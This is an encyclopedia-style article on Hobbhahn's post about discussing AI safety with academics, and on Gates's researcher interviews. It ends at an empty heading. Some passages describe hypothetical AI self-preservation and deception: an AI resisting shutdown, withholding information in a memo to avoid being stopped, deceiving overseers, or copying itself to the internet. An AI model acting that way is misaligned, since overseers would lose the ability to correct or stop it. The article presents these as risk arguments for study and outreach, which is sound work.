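# Marius Hobbhahn's "Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety"

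## The post, its author and the conversations behind it

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* is a forum post by Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in machine learning in Tübingen, Germany. He published it on 10 October 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about the dangers of advanced AI took place. It also appeared on the related AI Alignment Forum and Effective Altruism Forum. Over several years, Hobbhahn had talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, from bachelor's students to senior faculty. His main claim is that they were more open to the subject than he had expected, but that even those who agreed the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on. The post also gives practical advice for holding such conversations. It is separate from Vael Gates's study of the same year, which was based on interviews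 with 97 AI researchers.

In his online CV, Hobbhahn lists bachelor's degrees in cognitive science and computer science, a master's in machine learning, and a doctorate under Philipp Hennig on making Bayesian machine learning methods, which keep track of uncertainty, fast enough for large problems. By the time of the post, he was also working part-time for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, and had received a 2022 grant for independent AI safety research. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, where he is chief executive. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI model deceives people while pursuing hidden goals of its own. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) is his account of giving evidence to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

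### Terms and setting

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing harm from AI. Hobbhahn mostly means preventing harm from very capable systems that do not do what people intend. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI, such as mass surveillance by a government. Many of the academics Hobbhahn met found it easier to worry about misuse than about unintended harm. Extinction risk, or "X-risk" in the post, is the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently disempowers it.

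Arguments for taking that risk seriously usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most or all human intellectual work. Researchers define AGI differently across studies, and their results depend on the definition. Many of the arguments also rely on instrumental incentives. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because both would help it reach that goal.

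Hobbhahn talked mostly to machine learning (ML) researchers, who study systems that learn from data, or students training to become ML researchers. Their careers depend on publishing, above all at the field's three main conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. LessWrong files the post under "fieldbuilding", its term for work meant to bring more people into a research field.

The AI safety field was small in October 2022. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) estimated that about 400 people worked in it full-time, 300 of them on technical research. His update three years later, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, put the total at about 1,100, with most of the growth in non-technical work. Hobbhahn wrote that academics often regarded the AI safety community as "not serious" or "too abstract". He told readers to assume they would be among the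 first people to raise the topic with the person they were talking to.

The technology was also less familiar, so Hobbhahn's listeners had to picture a danger that few of them had any everyday experience of. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, seven weeks after the post appeared. Hobbhahn used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as his example of a capable model and asked people to imagine where a similar system might be in ten years.

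### How the conversations took place

Hobbhahn counts short chats, long discussions, group meetings and invited talks as conversations. Most were with PhD students. In Tübingen he also spoke to many bachelor's and master's students, some postdocs and a few professors. He gave an introductory talk in his own lab and another for the community around ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. He also helped found an AI safety reading group in Tübingen. He and his co-founders later closed it because they found it more efficient to send people to online groups, such as those of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

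At two larger events, Hobbhahn reached people he would not otherwise have met. His poster for these events, titled "AI safety introduction - questions welcome", took about an hour to make and was mainly meant to get people talking.

Hobbhahn and Nikos Bosse presented their AI safety poster at the ELLIS Doctoral Symposium in Alicante, Spain, less than three weeks before the post. ELLIS Alicante's *ELLIS Doctoral Symposium 2022* announced the meeting for 19 to 23 September and asked participants to bring a poster or run a session on tools, on any topic with a strong machine learning component, so a poster on AI safety needed no special invitation. It had plenty of competition, as De Miguel (2022), in *ELLIS Doctoral Symposium 2022*, counted 150 PhD students from 18 countries. The theme of the week was "AI for Good", and the programme included a panel on algorithmic fairness and a talk on AI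 in education and disaster recovery. These students had therefore spent days hearing about the ethics of AI, but mostly about problems other than the one on the poster, which may be part of the reason some of the people Hobbhahn met took "AI safety" to mean fairness.

ELLIS Alicante's *Organizers* lists Hobbhahn on the student team that ran the symposium. According to his CV, he had also led the organisation of the previous year's edition, which had 100 participants.

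He showed the same poster at the boot camp of his doctoral school, the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS). The school describes the boot camp as an off-site training event in Blaubeuren, with scientific talks, panel discussions and social activities for its doctoral students. Hobbhahn estimated that about 200 people attended.

### What evidence of this kind can show

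Hobbhahn's figure of 100 to 200 is unclear because he uses it for both the number of academics he talked to and the number of conversations he had, and he does not explain whether a talk counts once or once for every listener. The two poster events alone had about 350 participants between them, more than his highest figure for everyone he had spoken to, so many of them never discussed the subject with him. Those who did had walked up to a poster about AI safety that invited questions, while people who found the topic silly could walk past. This selection makes the audience look more open than the population it comes from, which weakens the first half of his claim in particular.

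Hobbhahn mentions no recordings, notes or tallies. He wrote down his impressions from several years of conversations, and he alone judged which ones had gone well. He also had a stake in the outcome, since he wanted academics to take AI safety seriously and at first hoped to persuade them to work on it. Many of his listeners were colleagues or fellow students, who had social reasons to be polite about a friend's cause.

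There was no comparison group either. When Hobbhahn reports that one way of opening a conversation worked better than another, he is comparing conversations he had at different times with different people. Over those years he rose in standing from master's student to PhD student, his explanations improved with practice, and AI models became far more impressive. He lists these changes as possible reasons the conversations became easier, and adds that he might just have lowered his standards. The post doesn't provide enough information to separate these causes.

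Hobbhahn's admission that few people changed their work deserves more trust than his account of a friendly reception, because he had every reason to hope for converts. Still, he could only notice changes he heard about. He writes that he knows of people who got into AI safety because of conversations with him, but he gives no number and describes no systematic attempt to find out what the others did later.

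The post still has some value as evidence. A single observer can establish that something happens, for example that some professors respond with real interest or that certain objections recur, and anyone planning similar conversations can use that. But one person's recollections are not enough to estimate a rate, such as the share of PhD students who would take the problem seriously, or to measure the difference between two ways of presenting it. The sample is also narrow, consisting largely of European doctoral students in machine learning, many of them from one university town.

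Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive group, but he had talked with only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued, and he asked readers not to treat the pattern as strong evidence. When a commenter asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, he guessed that it depended on whether they expected AI to transform the world soon, but added that his sample was "too small to make any general inferences".

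A little over a year later, Hobbhahn reviewed his own post on LessWrong. By then he was talking less to academics and more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and he found people in general much more receptive. Most still did not act on what they heard, but more than he had expected spread the message or changed what they did. He guessed that these were still fewer than one in ten. This is his closest estimate of the effect of such conversations, and it describes a mostly different audience, after ChatGPT's release.

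### Reception on the forums

*EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* (2022), a digest of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, listed the post first among the week's top readings. One commenter on LessWrong thought that things would have gone very differently if the post had existed six years earlier, and asked whether anyone had paid for the work. Hobbhahn replied that nobody had, and that he thought the conversations had less impact than the commenter supposed. As a side effect, he said, parts of the European AI safety community now knew him as "the AI safety guy", and curious people had started to contact him unprompted.

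LessWrong users judged the post again in the site's annual review, in which they look back at the posts of an earlier year and vote on which were most important. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 333 people voted. Of the 5,330 posts from 2022, 168 reached the final vote and 161 ended with a positive score. Hobbhahn's came 103rd (listed as number 102 because the list starts at zero). This put it in the top two per cent of the year's posts, but in the lower half of the finalists and well short of the top 50, which LessWrong presented specially. A post needed at least one review to reach the final vote, and Hobbhahn had written one himself. The ranking reflects how much forum users valued the post and does not test whether its claims about academics were true.

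GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists links to *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* from six posts, one of them the voting results, and five comments. Gates later cited the post in a study of how AI researchers respond to different readings about AI risk.

The most direct use of Hobbhahn's work was at another poster session. *Poster Session on AI Safety* (2022) is a philosopher's report on presenting the alignment problem in New Orleans on 4 November 2022, at a meeting of the PPE Society, whose members work where philosophy meets politics and economics. The philosopher thanks Hobbhahn for sharing his poster and his experience of presenting it. Turnout was disappointing. The philosopher estimated that of some 380 people at the meeting, about 60 knew of the topic, 25 glanced at the poster and 8 stopped to read it or talk. Hobbhahn gives no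 such breakdown for his own two events, but this one suggests that few of the people at a meeting may engage with a poster. The philosopher also suspected that some people stayed away because they did not know the term "AGI" and did not want to show it. If so, people who walk past a poster have not necessarily rejected its argument.

In *Ways to buy time*, Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022) wanted more alignment researchers to work on delaying the arrival of AGI, and one of their main proposals was direct outreach to the people building it. They warned that badly prepared outreach could make those researchers lose respect for the safety community or leave them confused about the risks, and they suggested Hobbhahn's post and one by Gates to anyone who planned to try. They cited no particular finding from either post, and they noted that both dealt with academics, while they hoped to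 reach researchers at the leading AI companies.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at one of those companies, objected sharply to their proposal. He had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and only two had given an argument that did not strike him as clearly flawed. He expected large-scale outreach to spread mostly bad arguments, and bad arguments to produce useless research. His objection also applies to Hobbhahn's evidence, because a poor explanation can still leave a listener interested, and Hobbhahn had no way of checking what his listeners had understood. Like Hobbhahn, Shah had found that people who say AI safety is a good cause seldom go on to do anything about it. Another commenter, LawrenceC, answered that a general sense that the risk is real is valuable in itself, but agreed that the average attempt at outreach would probably do slightly more harm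 than good.

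## What the post reports and advises

Most of Hobbhahn's advice follows from his assumption that the listener is new to AI safety. He linked to a separate document, *Marius’ alignment pitch*, for the case he made in person. With the poster beside him, he often walked people through its five claims: bigger models trained on more data tend to perform better; powerful systems could become uncontrollable; researchers understand little of what happens inside them; any sufficiently powerful tool calls for great caution; and the people and institutions developing AI have poor incentives to be careful.

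### Opening with a technical problem

When Hobbhahn began with extinction risk, people were less likely to take him seriously. Technical problems got a better response, and he suggests five ways to open with one:

- Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they met in training, which could cause serious trouble once the systems are very powerful.
- A system capable enough to understand that it is in training has an incentive to deceive.
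- Researchers cannot easily see how a neural network reaches its decisions, and this will matter more as networks become more powerful.
- A powerful system that nobody understands could have large, unforeseen side effects when someone gives it a task in the real world, and could become uncontrollable.
- People with bad intentions could abuse the models, so governance will matter.

Some of these arguments require much more of a listener than others. According to *Marius' alignment pitch*, people who worked on neural networks kept nodding when Hobbhahn said that nobody understood the networks well. He usually said only that there were technical arguments for uncontrollability and deception, and offered to explain them. Misuse is hardly a technical problem, but most of his listeners already believed in it.

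In his simplest pitch, Hobbhahn asked people to imagine a successor to GPT-3 in ten years' time, then asked what could go wrong if nobody understood or could control it. This was usually enough for people to feel that somebody should work on the problem. To support the forecast, he showed a graph from Epoch of the trend towards larger models and pointed out that machines had already beaten people at chess, Go and many Atari games. People mostly accepted this, with some caveats, for example that not every kind of network improves so reliably with size.

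Hobbhahn understood why academics reacted badly to talk of extinction, because he reacts the same way to other predictions of doom. When people claim that nuclear power plants or the overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation, he is sceptical, mostly because he cannot think of a detailed mechanism. Someone who knows of no mechanism for AI has to find another reason for the claim, and an obvious one is that the speaker wants attention. They may also suspect "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody demands action by naming an enormous harm, however improbable. In the pitch document, Hobbhahn suggests arguing that a 10 per cent chance of AI going really badly is enough reason to work on safety full-time. Ten per cent is far too high to count as Pascal's mugging, but the argument only works on someone who already has grounds to accept the figure.

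Two LessWrong users questioned this advice. Nisan pointed out that Hobbhahn's poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, and asked whether that wasn't alarmist. The user harfe argued that some misunderstandings about AI safety would persist if presentations left out extinction. Hobbhahn replied that he only advised against starting with it. He said many of his conversations reached the topic, but only after 30 minutes of back and forth. He also found it more persuasive to say that the arguments were plausible and the experts highly uncertain than to say "We're all gonna die".

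Hobbhahn goes further in the post than in these replies, writing that he found it easier not to mention extinction unless people asked. harfe has a good point against that approach, because someone who chats for ten minutes at a poster and does not ask will leave without hearing the main reason many people work in the field. When another reader asked whether anyone had come to accept a real risk of extinction, Hobbhahn said probably not in a first conversation. He thought that several people had found the argument interesting and gradually come to see it as more plausible.

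The best opening may also depend on the listener's politics. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychology professor, had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics over six years. He agreed with almost everything in the post, but had found that academics on the left often responded better to arguments about algorithmic bias or unemployment, and libertarians to arguments about censorship and authoritarian rule. Conservatives were quite responsive to extinction risk, which Miller attributed to their seeing civilisation as fragile. This is also one person's impression, but it suggests that extinction risk may have been poorly received partly because of whom Hobbhahn was talking to.

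### Saying exactly what the problem is

When Hobbhahn said "AI safety", many people thought he meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. These all count as AI safety on a very broad definition, but he meant alignment. He could usually clear up the confusion quickly, and he blamed it on the AI safety community for explaining itself badly until fairly recently. harfe blamed the name and proposed "AGI safety" or "AGI alignment", but Hobbhahn thought the label mattered much less than the arguments.

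In *Marius’ alignment pitch*, Hobbhahn explains that he talks about "uncontrollability" because it is less weird than alignment, which raises vague questions such as whom the AI should be aligned to. People can agree that an uncontrollable machine would be bad without answering those questions. Karl von Wendt, a commenter on the post, had also argued for speaking of "uncontrollable AI". Hobbhahn was not sure whether the preference was cultural, since most of the PhD students he talked to came from Europe. ZY, a later commenter, complained that the safety community sometimes gives its concepts names that already mean something else in academia, and that searches for some of its other terms turn up only LessWrong and blog posts.

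Being concrete mattered most when the subject was unintended harm. Most of Hobbhahn's listeners could easily imagine a country using AI to build a surveillance state, but found it much harder to imagine a system doing harm that nobody wanted. They felt strongly that AI was just a tool and would do what people asked. After some discussion, they usually agreed that the idea was less crazy than it had sounded. Hobbhahn advised speakers to expect an audience that had never heard of alignment and to use simple examples. He did not conclude that they should talk about misuse instead because it is easier to accept.

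His own usual example was a boat-racing game. The designers gave an AI agent points for hitting targets along the course, expecting it to finish the race. The agent found that it could score more by circling and hitting the same few targets repeatedly. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system does what the reward encourages but not what the designers wanted. *Marius’ alignment pitch* uses the story to argue that setting a goal is not enough and people need to look inside a network to check what it has learned.

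Concrete claims are also easier to check. A commenter, jacob_cannell, asked for the source of a claim that language models already had internet access and could take actions on millions of machines. Hobbhahn pointed to two early systems, then conceded that he had probably overstated the claim. An expert who noticed such a mistake in conversation might well stop trusting the rest of the pitch.

### Explaining instead of convincing

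At first, Hobbhahn tried to convince people that AI safety mattered and that they should consider working on it. By that standard most conversations felt like failures, since people rarely change their lives because of one discussion. Trying to convince people also made him less willing to engage with criticism, because he was assuming he was right. He later aimed only to explain why some people think AI safety matters. That let him treat his own view as his best working hypothesis and use objections to improve it.

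Hobbhahn learned a lot from listening to academics. Some noticed when he skipped a step in his reasoning, and some asked questions that sent him back to the literature. Some pointed him to papers he hadn't known about on robustness or on interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally). Others could tell him whether a method worked in practice or which code to use. He came to think the safety community sometimes redoes work that academics have already done.

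Hobbhahn thought listeners preferred explanations too, because they could draw their own conclusions. He wrote that someone who tries hard to convince a stranger can come across like a Jehovah's Witness or a seller of fake Gucci bags. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, similarly likens academics' suspicion of the alignment community to what people feel towards "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion" in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

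Explaining AI safety to academics can be worthwhile even if they don't change their research. Academics review papers, make funding decisions and teach the next generation, so their opinion of the field matters to the people who work in it. Hobbhahn added that people who have taken one speaker seriously are less likely to think the next one crazy.

Hobbhahn was still not neutral after this change of aim, and he says that explaining also worked better for getting people to care. When a reader asked for the best case he had heard against extinction risk, he listed four objections: AI is a tool and will stay controllable, people have fixed big problems before, current systems are mostly hype, and progress is slow enough to leave time for solutions. He admitted to being heavily biased, but thought most dismissals rested on "vibes" rather than careful answers to the arguments for risk. He does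 not give any of these objections in full, so readers cannot tell whether he heard a good one and failed to recognize it.

### What to send and what to suggest

Hobbhahn found that PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even preprints without peer review. He especially recommended three texts: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *AGI safety from first principles*. He linked to the AI Alignment Forum for the last of these, rather than to a paper. To explain deception, he usually summarised a paper by Richard Ngo, who also wrote *AGI safety from first principles*.

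*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits his advice especially well. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), it took concerns that began with writers on extinction risk and turned them into a technical agenda with five problems:

- negative side effects, meaning damage a system does while pursuing its task
- reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended
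- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people cannot check everything it does
- safe exploration, or trying out new behaviour without causing harm
- robustness to distributional shift, or coping with conditions that differ from those in training

A machine learning researcher can find all of these worth solving without any opinion about extinction.

Once people accepted that there was a problem, they usually asked what they could do. Hobbhahn looked for a way into AI safety from their current research. If they worked in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, he suggested reward design or inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from observed behaviour. He suggested interpretability to people who were making neural networks more capable. The route was longer for someone with a narrow topic in robotics, so he offered several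 options and talked about whichever one excited them. He also told people that he did not expect any current approach to solve the whole problem, even if it fully succeeded.

Some people took the easier option of describing their existing research as safety work. Hobbhahn admits that he once did this too. He recommends pointing it out kindly. When a reader asked how, he said he asked simple questions about what problem the research addresses, why the approach is a good one, and why the problem matters for AI safety. Another reader doubted that people who only wanted to relabel their work wanted to contribute at all. Hobbhahn answered that they might consider other options once someone pointed out the relabeling, though he expected most not to change their research much.

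His method works best for people whose research is already close to machine learning. Miller, who mostly talks to behavioural and biological scientists, said that the brighter ones got excited when they learned that alignment involves human values, which many of them research. When they asked whether AI safety researchers would respect their expertise and want to work with them, Miller had to answer "Probably not". A staff member at PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other fields, replied that it existed to solve this problem. The philosopher who borrowed Hobbhahn's poster had the same problem. In *Poster Session on AI Safety*, he regrets not displaying a list of research questions for his audience, but he could think of only a couple.

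Some survey evidence supports Miller's complaint. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The technical researchers tended to value research with human participants less, and they collaborated less across disciplines. This suggests that a psychologist may need to defend their methods to technical researchers, though it does not show that those researchers would turn a psychologist away.

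### An illustrative conversation

This invented conversation follows the advice in the post and the pitch document. A PhD student in reinforcement learning stops at the poster. She is training a simulated robot arm to stack bricks. The speaker asks about her project before telling her about the boat race. She replies that she rewarded the arm for raising the underside of a brick, and it learned to flip the brick upside down.

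She says she simply corrected the reward. The speaker agrees that this works when she can watch the failure in a simulator, but asks what she would do with a far more capable system whose behaviour she could not check. Such a system might also resist correction, because a new reward would interfere with its existing goal. The speaker adds that current systems are too weak to do this, and that researchers disagree about how serious the danger is.

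The student is more worried about governments using AI to spy on people. The speaker accepts that this is a real danger and explains that a surveillance system does what its owner wants, whereas her robot arm did something she did not want. If she asks about extinction, the speaker says there are plausible arguments that AI could cause it and a lot of uncertainty.

When she asks what she could do, the speaker mentions reward design and inverse reinforcement learning. For example, she could have the arm infer its goal from demonstrations of stacking and see whether it still flips the bricks. She wonders whether her current project, making the arm learn faster, already counts as safety research. The speaker asks which safety problem faster learning would solve, and she cannot think of one. At the end, the speaker sends her *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because it covers reward hacking,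 and does not ask her to commit to anything. She can try the experiment in her own simulator, and it might lead to a publishable paper.

### Senior academics and career risk

Hobbhahn found bachelor's and master's students the most receptive, although they were often years away from doing research and some did not know enough machine learning to discuss the details. He suggests three reasons why postdocs and professors were more dismissive. Most of their status depended on their current field, which gave them a strong motive to stay in it. They had much more power and experience than he did. They had also seen waves of excitement about AI come and go, and were used to systems that worked much worse than promised.

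The practical response depends on which of these reasons matters most. A more senior speaker could have done better with the same arguments if professors were unimpressed by a PhD student, but if they remembered too many false promises, only better AI would change their minds. Readers of the post leaned towards the second explanation. One, whose father works alongside machine learning researchers, thought it accounted for a large part of the effect. Another, Collin, thought the biggest obstacle for most academics was perhaps their belief that advanced AI was still far off.

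PhD students could follow the technical arguments and were mostly interested, but changing topic could jeopardize their careers. They needed publications to finish their doctorates and even more, ideally in prestigious venues and with many citations, to get a good postdoc. In *Marius' alignment pitch*, Hobbhahn writes that work directly on safety was harder to publish, and that time spent thinking about safety usually meant fewer papers. Students who had already built a research agenda also found it hard to leave. Mentioning established academics in the field, such as Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, helped a little. People often cared most about seeing how they could combine safety work with an academic career.

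One commenter, Gurkenglas, proposed telling academics that AI would probably upend the world before 2040, so 20-year career plans made no sense. Hobbhahn replied that most people would think the speaker was crazy, and that even most people in alignment did not expect things to move so fast.

Safety work is probably less of a career risk in academia now. The 2027 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence has a special track on alignment, with topics including reward modelling, which is intended to put alignment on the same level as capabilities research (AAAI, 2026). Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic", although academics still have far less computing power than companies and often lack access to the leading models. Tübingen, where Hobbhahn held many of his conversations, now has a research group on AI safety and alignment,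 according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*.

### Why the conversations became easier

Hobbhahn thought his conversations in 2022 were much more fruitful than those three years earlier. He credited his own practice and seniority, the progress of AI, and other people in the field, who had learned to describe the risk in more detail and in language that academics use. He also thought it helped that he could now refer to respected academics who took the risk seriously.

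The lawmakers and journalists he talked to later were even more receptive, although he guessed that fewer than one in ten acted on what they heard. He wrote in his review of the post that the idea of people building something smarter than themselves without knowing how to control it turned out to be "quite intuitively scary". This is his old argument about uncontrollability without the technical detail, and it still does not mention extinction.

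## What interviews and calls with researchers found

Before Hobbhahn published his post, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had interviewed 97 researchers and presented the main arguments for AI risk to them. Gates worked from a common list of questions, had the interviews transcribed and wrote to most of the participants again months later. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 83 of the researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts. Other people can therefore check what those researchers said, but not what was said in Hobbhahn's conversations.

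### How Gates ran the interviews

Gates held the interviews on Zoom between 2 February and 4 March 2022. Each took 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates paid the participants. For 92 of the interviews, Gates picked people at random from those who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five were with recommended experts. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates says these five were generally more senior and had thought about alignment an unusual amount.

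The invitation described a study of how active AI researchers see AI and its future. It mentioned benefits and risks but not AI safety. Gates recalled that usually under 5 per cent of the conference authors replied, and thought this favoured friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the money. That bias is serious but differs from Hobbhahn's, because the people at his posters had approached something labelled AI safety, whereas Gates's participants had only agreed to talk about AI.

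The sample included 38 PhD students, 8 postdocs and 15 professors of various ranks. About two-thirds of the interviewees worked only in academia. More than half worked in the United States, whereas Hobbhahn talked mostly to Europeans.

Gates, like Hobbhahn, was not neutral. In a Stanford talk that June, Gates (2022) said existential risk was their biggest worry about AI and thought it quite possible that AGI would cut their own life short. Gates also argued back when researchers raised objections in the interviews, so the same researchers might have answered a questionnaire differently.

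### What researchers thought of the arguments

Gates did not define AGI precisely, but described very general systems that might be able to replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives, and asked whether this would ever happen and when. At some point in the interview, 73 of the 97 interviewees said that it would. Of those 73, 32 per cent suggested a date within 50 years, 40 per cent a date 50 to 200 years away, and 18 per cent a later one. A very wide range was given by 28 per cent, and some people gave more than one answer. Only 23 of all 97 interviewees, about a quarter, ever suggested a date within 50 years.

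Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also gave an estimate of when it might. Gates's team checked four of these nine interviews and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, so some people may have changed their minds as they talked.

Gates introduced the alignment problem with the example of a "CEO AI" told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. They explained that researchers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise. They then asked what participants thought of the claim that very capable systems will "fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous.

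In the example for instrumental incentives, the same CEO AI noticed that its plans were failing because people kept shutting it down. If it needed human approval, it might write a memo that left out inconvenient information. Gates asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems "will have an incentive" to make sure "they are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals". The argument again included the claim that this is dangerous. Both questions combine a prediction with a judgement about danger, so a researcher could accept only half of the argument.

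Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point. Those numbers add up to 113, so at least 18 people said both. Gates's team usually counted anyone who had ever called the argument valid as accepting it, which gives an acceptance rate of 58 per cent. At most 37 people, or 39 per cent, called it valid without ever calling it invalid. Responses to the instrumental argument were similarly split. Of the 91 people who responded, 55 called it valid at some point and 51 called it invalid at some point.

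These counts also depend on how the team labelled the transcripts. One assistant did most of the labelling, and Gates helped and sometimes corrected the labels. They did not work blind, and Gates did not systematically double-check the labels. A different team might have counted some of the more hesitant answers differently.

About 76 per cent of participants had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent of AI alignment. Gates noted that people who recognised the word "alignment" could not necessarily define it. This supports Hobbhahn's advice to explain the problem from the beginning, even to people who publish at the leading conferences.

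Opinions also varied between research areas. Some 57 per cent of computer vision researchers never called the alignment argument valid, compared with 30 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers. Each group had only about 20 people, and Gates warned against trusting most of the results by field. But the difference is plausible, because reinforcement learning researchers choose rewards in their work and have often seen a system exploit a badly chosen one.

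### Objections and replies

Gates's talk listed the researchers' main objections and gave replies to many of them:

| Objection | Gates's reply |
|---|---|
| Normal progress in AI will solve alignment. | The companies building the systems may have other goals. |
| Humans have alignment problems too. | Most people have far less power than a general AI would. They also resemble one another, while an AI's values could be much more alien. |
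| Developers will test systems and choose their goals carefully. | A system that resists shutdown may leave developers with only one chance to get it right. |
| People can physically stop the AI. | An AI as intelligent as a person might expect this and copy itself to the internet. |
| Humans or other AIs will oversee it. | Good oversight would help a lot, but an AI that thinks better than its overseer could deceive them. |
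| Nobody needs to tell the AI that it can be shut down. | It would probably work this out from dealing with the real world. |
| Nobody can foresee the failures of such distant systems. | This is a good reason to wait if AGI is 300 years away, but not if it might be 10 to 40 years away. |

Some researchers also argued that perfect alignment was unnecessary. People who rejected the instrumental argument most often said that designers would not give a system such an objective or that there would be oversight.

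Gates conceded that AI systems in 2022 did not show instrumental incentives, and attributed this to the systems' weak reasoning and simple environments. Some of the researchers who did not want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples in current systems, but Gates could only offer the boat-racing game that Hobbhahn also used. That game shows a badly chosen reward but no resistance to shutdown.

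For people who think AGI will never happen, Gates's team advised having examples of recent progress ready and explaining why the limits of current systems might not last. They thought an AI researcher with a strong technical background might do this best. Many interviewees assumed that companies, governments or society in general would keep AI under control. The team suggested telling them how small and poorly funded the safety field was compared with the effort to build more capable systems.

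*AI Safety Arguments*, an interactive online guide, takes most of its objections and counterarguments directly from Gates's interviews. Readers who disagree with an argument can choose their objection, read a reply and record whether they find it plausible.

### Misuse, research problems and action

Seventeen of Gates's interviewees said that misuse was a bigger problem than misaligned AGI. Hobbhahn heard this from most of the people he talked to, but the two results do not necessarily conflict, because Gates had no question comparing the dangers. These 17 raised the point themselves, and others may have agreed without mentioning it. Another 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates thought this might have influenced the responses.

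The interviews support Hobbhahn much more clearly on the value of concrete research problems. Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would need more knowledge, a specific research question, or some incentive. Others had different priorities or didn't think they had the right skills. Gates concluded that outreach should offer projects close to what people already do, since few researchers want to change fields.

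The figure of 13 out of 55 probably overstates researchers' interest. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI was impossible, to avoid frustrating them. Gates also asked the question in many different ways, and more often in later interviews.

Agreement with the alignment argument made almost no difference to people's interest in alignment research. Among those who answered both questions, 32 per cent of the people who called the argument valid were interested in such research or already doing it, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. The comparison covers only 50 people, and the sceptics among them may have been unusually willing to talk. Even so, the result fits Hobbhahn's observation that people can accept the problem without wanting to work on it.

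On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the participants to ask whether the interviews had lasting effects. The other 11 had already given permission to share their transcripts, so Gates did not contact them again. Of the 82 people who replied, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had caused them to take a new action at work.

Gates asked only for yes-or-no answers, so a new action could be anything from reading a paper to starting a project, and a lasting effect could mean that someone had become more sceptical. People who had not accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect.

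None of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research later reported a new action. All 12 people who reported one had either said no to such research or not answered the question. About three of the 11 interested people who replied to the follow-up would have reported an action if their rate had matched that of the people who said no. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat interest expressed in conversation as a sign of what someone will do.

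The 15 per cent is higher than Hobbhahn's later guess that fewer than one in ten people meaningfully changed what they did. However, Gates's question had a lower threshold, and their participants had discussed the subject one-to-one for up to an hour. Both figures suggest that most people do nothing new after such a conversation.

### Are senior researchers more dismissive?

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* offers some support for Hobbhahn's impression that more senior people were more dismissive. It uses a survey of machine learning researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts between June and August 2022, in which those with five years of experience or less saw greater risks from high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that outperform human workers at every task). The analysis also presents Gates's and Hobbhahn's findings as largely in agreement,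 for example that less experienced academics were more sympathetic.

Gates's data do not show that pattern. Age made little difference to whether people accepted the arguments, and those who rejected them were, if anything, a couple of years younger. People in more senior positions were more likely to have heard of alignment.

Gates also looked at researchers' h-index, a measure of how widely their work is cited. Someone with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Those who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index than the others, but a few heavily cited people could have raised that average. When the team compared participants by rank, which reduces the influence of extreme values, the link between h-index and accepting the arguments was not statistically significant.

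The link with university ranking was stronger. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The team tested many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of tests, so some apparent links may be due to chance.

These measures differ because a young researcher at a leading university can have many citations, while someone with 20 years of experience may have few. It is possible that experienced researchers worry somewhat less on average while prominent ones are more open to the arguments. The evidence does not support expecting professors in general to dismiss AI safety.

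Gates's personal impression was closer to Hobbhahn's. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates writes that established people have more settled views of the world and need more dialogue before they change their minds. Gates criticises young effective altruists for sometimes treating researchers as easily influenced versions of themselves. Gates also thought the interviewer's manner and standing mattered, and that their own friendliness, knowledge of AI and position at Stanford had probably helped.

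### Arkose's calls

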